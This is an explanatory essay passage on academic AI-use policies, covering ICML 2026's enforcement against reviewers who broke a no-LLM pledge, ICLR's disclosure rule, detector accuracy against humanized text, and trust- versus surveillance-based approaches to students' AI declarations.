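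Evidence on how AI detection affects students' trust is mostly testimony. Participants in Wonkhe's focus groups said AI declarations destroy trust, and a languages student avoided AI partly because declaring it might affect how lecturers marked the work. In the accompanying survey, students ranked ethics and the value of learning far above the risk of detection when deciding how to use AI. Students may overstate their principles, but if the ranking is even roughly right, many have a large m, and a policy built around q targets a minority.

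### Peer review at ICML 2026

ICML combined the two approaches in 2026 by letting peer reviewers choose a rule and then checking whether they followed it. Policy A banned the use of language models, while Policy B let reviewers use them to understand papers and polish reviews. According to ICML's *Intro LLM Policy*, authors could insist that their papers be reviewed under Policy A, but any reviewer who was an author on such a paper also had to be willing to follow it. The restriction therefore applied to both sides, as in the experiments where control did no harm. The organizers report in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) that no reviewer who strongly preferred Policy B had to follow Policy A.

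The organizers then checked the Policy A reviews with their own method, which did not rely on generic AI-text detectors, and a person verified every flag. They found AI use in 795 reviews by 506 reviewers. They deleted those reviews and removed 51 reviewers who had used AI in more than half of theirs. Each submission had to designate a reviewer to be considered, and the organizers rejected 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions, because their designated reviewers had broken the rule. ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* had already warned publicly that reviewers who violate the AI policy may have all their own submissions rejected.

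The 795 reviews were about 1% of all reviews at the conference, but that figure understates how often reviewers broke their agreement, because the total includes Policy B reviews and the organizers took action only under Policy A. The check was also easy to get around. The organizers think it may have caught only the most careless reviewers, who pasted a model's output straight into the form, and nobody knows how many others used AI more carefully.

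In the model's terms, ICML had set d close to zero at the start, since a reviewer who wanted to use AI could ask for Policy B. At least 506 people still agreed to a ban and then broke it. Some may have expected not to need AI and then run out of time. By then, reviewers under Policy A couldn't disclose their AI use without admitting a violation. Letting them switch policies partway through, before submitting a review, might have produced some honest reports.

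The check's great strength was its accuracy. The organizers put the chance of wrongly flagging even one review among all those under Policy A at 1 in 10,000. They enforced only this policy, which banned models completely, so any proof that a model was used proved a breach. Enforcing Policy B would have required them to distinguish polishing from drafting, which Saha and colleagues consider impossible with current detectors. Nihar Shah, one of Saha's co-authors, was also the conference's scientific integrity chair.

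The organizers expressed regret for the disruption that enforcement caused, as some papers lost reviews and some that already had a full set were rejected. They expected that reviewers who had lost their own papers might stop responding. *ICML 2026 Area Chair Experience* reports that one of the papers whose reviewing its author oversaw was rejected on these grounds. A rejection also affects co-authors, who may not have known what the reviewer did. And because the organizers did not judge intentions or the quality of the reviews, a conscientious reviewer who had taken a shortcut once could lose a paper just like one who had done no work.

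Some reviewers wrote to the organizers to accept responsibility, but these honest reports came after the check had established the facts. ICML had no comparison group without a check, so its figures can't show whether the check deterred anyone. ICML used randomization in assigning the two policies, partly to compare their outcomes, but any results will concern the policies' effects on reviewing, not necessarily on honesty.

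ICLR took a different approach the same year. It allowed authors and reviewers to use language models if they disclosed it, and announced that it would reject papers that used them extensively without disclosure. This policy keeps d low while the writer is working and S high for those who hide their use. The policy's weakness is q, because the conference still has to establish that undisclosed use occurred.

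### Checks that reward concealment

A check encourages honesty only if it catches liars more often than people who told the truth. Karr and colleagues found that detectors flagged 38% to 80% of abstracts that a model had edited but under 4% of those put through a humanizer. If a university imposed the 50-mark sanction on every flagged essay, whether or not the student declared AI use, then at those rates a student who declared the editing and submitted the text as it was would lose 19 to 40 marks on average, while one who humanized the text and declared nothing would lose less than 2. Even at the lower flag rate, only someone with m above 17 would choose honesty.

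Changing the threshold would not help much. Pangram flagged between 80% and 85% of the edited versions of the recent abstracts at every threshold Karr and colleagues tried from 0.4 to 0.6.

These numbers come from a bad case, because the editing went beyond correcting grammar. Pangram and GPTZero labeled only about 3% of Saha and colleagues' polished peer reviews "AI". At that rate, the honest writer's expected loss would fall to 1.5 marks. The effect on honesty depends heavily on the text and on how the institution treats "mixed" verdicts.

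The simplest remedy is to attach no consequences to a flag that fits the permitted editing a student has declared. The detector then puts at risk mainly students who declared nothing. NeurIPS did something similar when it tolerated higher detector scores from authors who had declared some AI use. A student could still declare only polishing to explain away the flag on an essay that a chatbot drafted. A detector cannot settle that case, but saved drafts or a conversation about how the student wrote the essay might.

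### Stakes, clear rules and accurate checks

Surveillance makes most sense when the stakes are high and the check is accurate. Supervised exams meet both conditions, so Princeton and Stanford could return to them without first finding a reliable way to detect AI-written text. The admissions essays show what can happen when the stakes are high and a signature is the only safeguard.

For low-stakes work such as a weekly response paper, trust is the better choice. Students gain little by hiding AI use, a false accusation would do more damage than a missed case, and an instructor loses little by not penalizing students who declare it. The instructor then learns how students actually use AI, which helps in setting the next assignment.

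Where the rules are unclear, checks punish confused students as well as dishonest ones. *AIDetection* (2025) describes a course that allowed AI if students acknowledged it, a requirement they largely ignored. The instructor gave them scenarios, asked whether each required acknowledgment, and showed them the correct answers. Most had struggled to apply the policy, often because they thought of Grammarly's AI as a text editor or assumed that Google's AI summaries didn't count. The instructor then required anyone who had used AI without acknowledging it to email the details, and every student whose work had raised suspicion turned out to have used it. Students acknowledged AI use correctly in later submissions.

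This was one course without a comparison group, and the students learned the rules and that the instructor was paying attention at the same time, so either could explain the improvement. But the students who had mistaken Grammarly for an ordinary editor could not have declared it correctly however high q was, so explaining the rule first seems easier and fairer.

A later test of understanding can change how students use AI, even if nobody checks their declarations of AI use. In Wonkhe's focus groups, a math student worked carefully through her AI-assisted assignments because she had an exam at the end of the semester. A computing student on a module with only coursework had let AI structure a whole assignment on "autopilot". These are only two students, but others described the same pattern. However, some students found interview-style assessments distressing.

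Nobody has yet randomly assigned writers to a trust-based or a surveillance-based regime and compared how truthfully they declared AI use. Tabach's design could be adapted to do this, because the software logged every exchange with the chatbot, and a researcher could compare each writer's declaration with the log. Half the writers could be told that declaring AI use would reduce their payment, and half that it would not. Within each half, some would face a real chance of an accurate check, with a penalty for undeclared use. Reliably detecting a rise in truthful declarations from 70% to 80% would require about 290 writers in each of the four groups, or nearly 1,200 in total.
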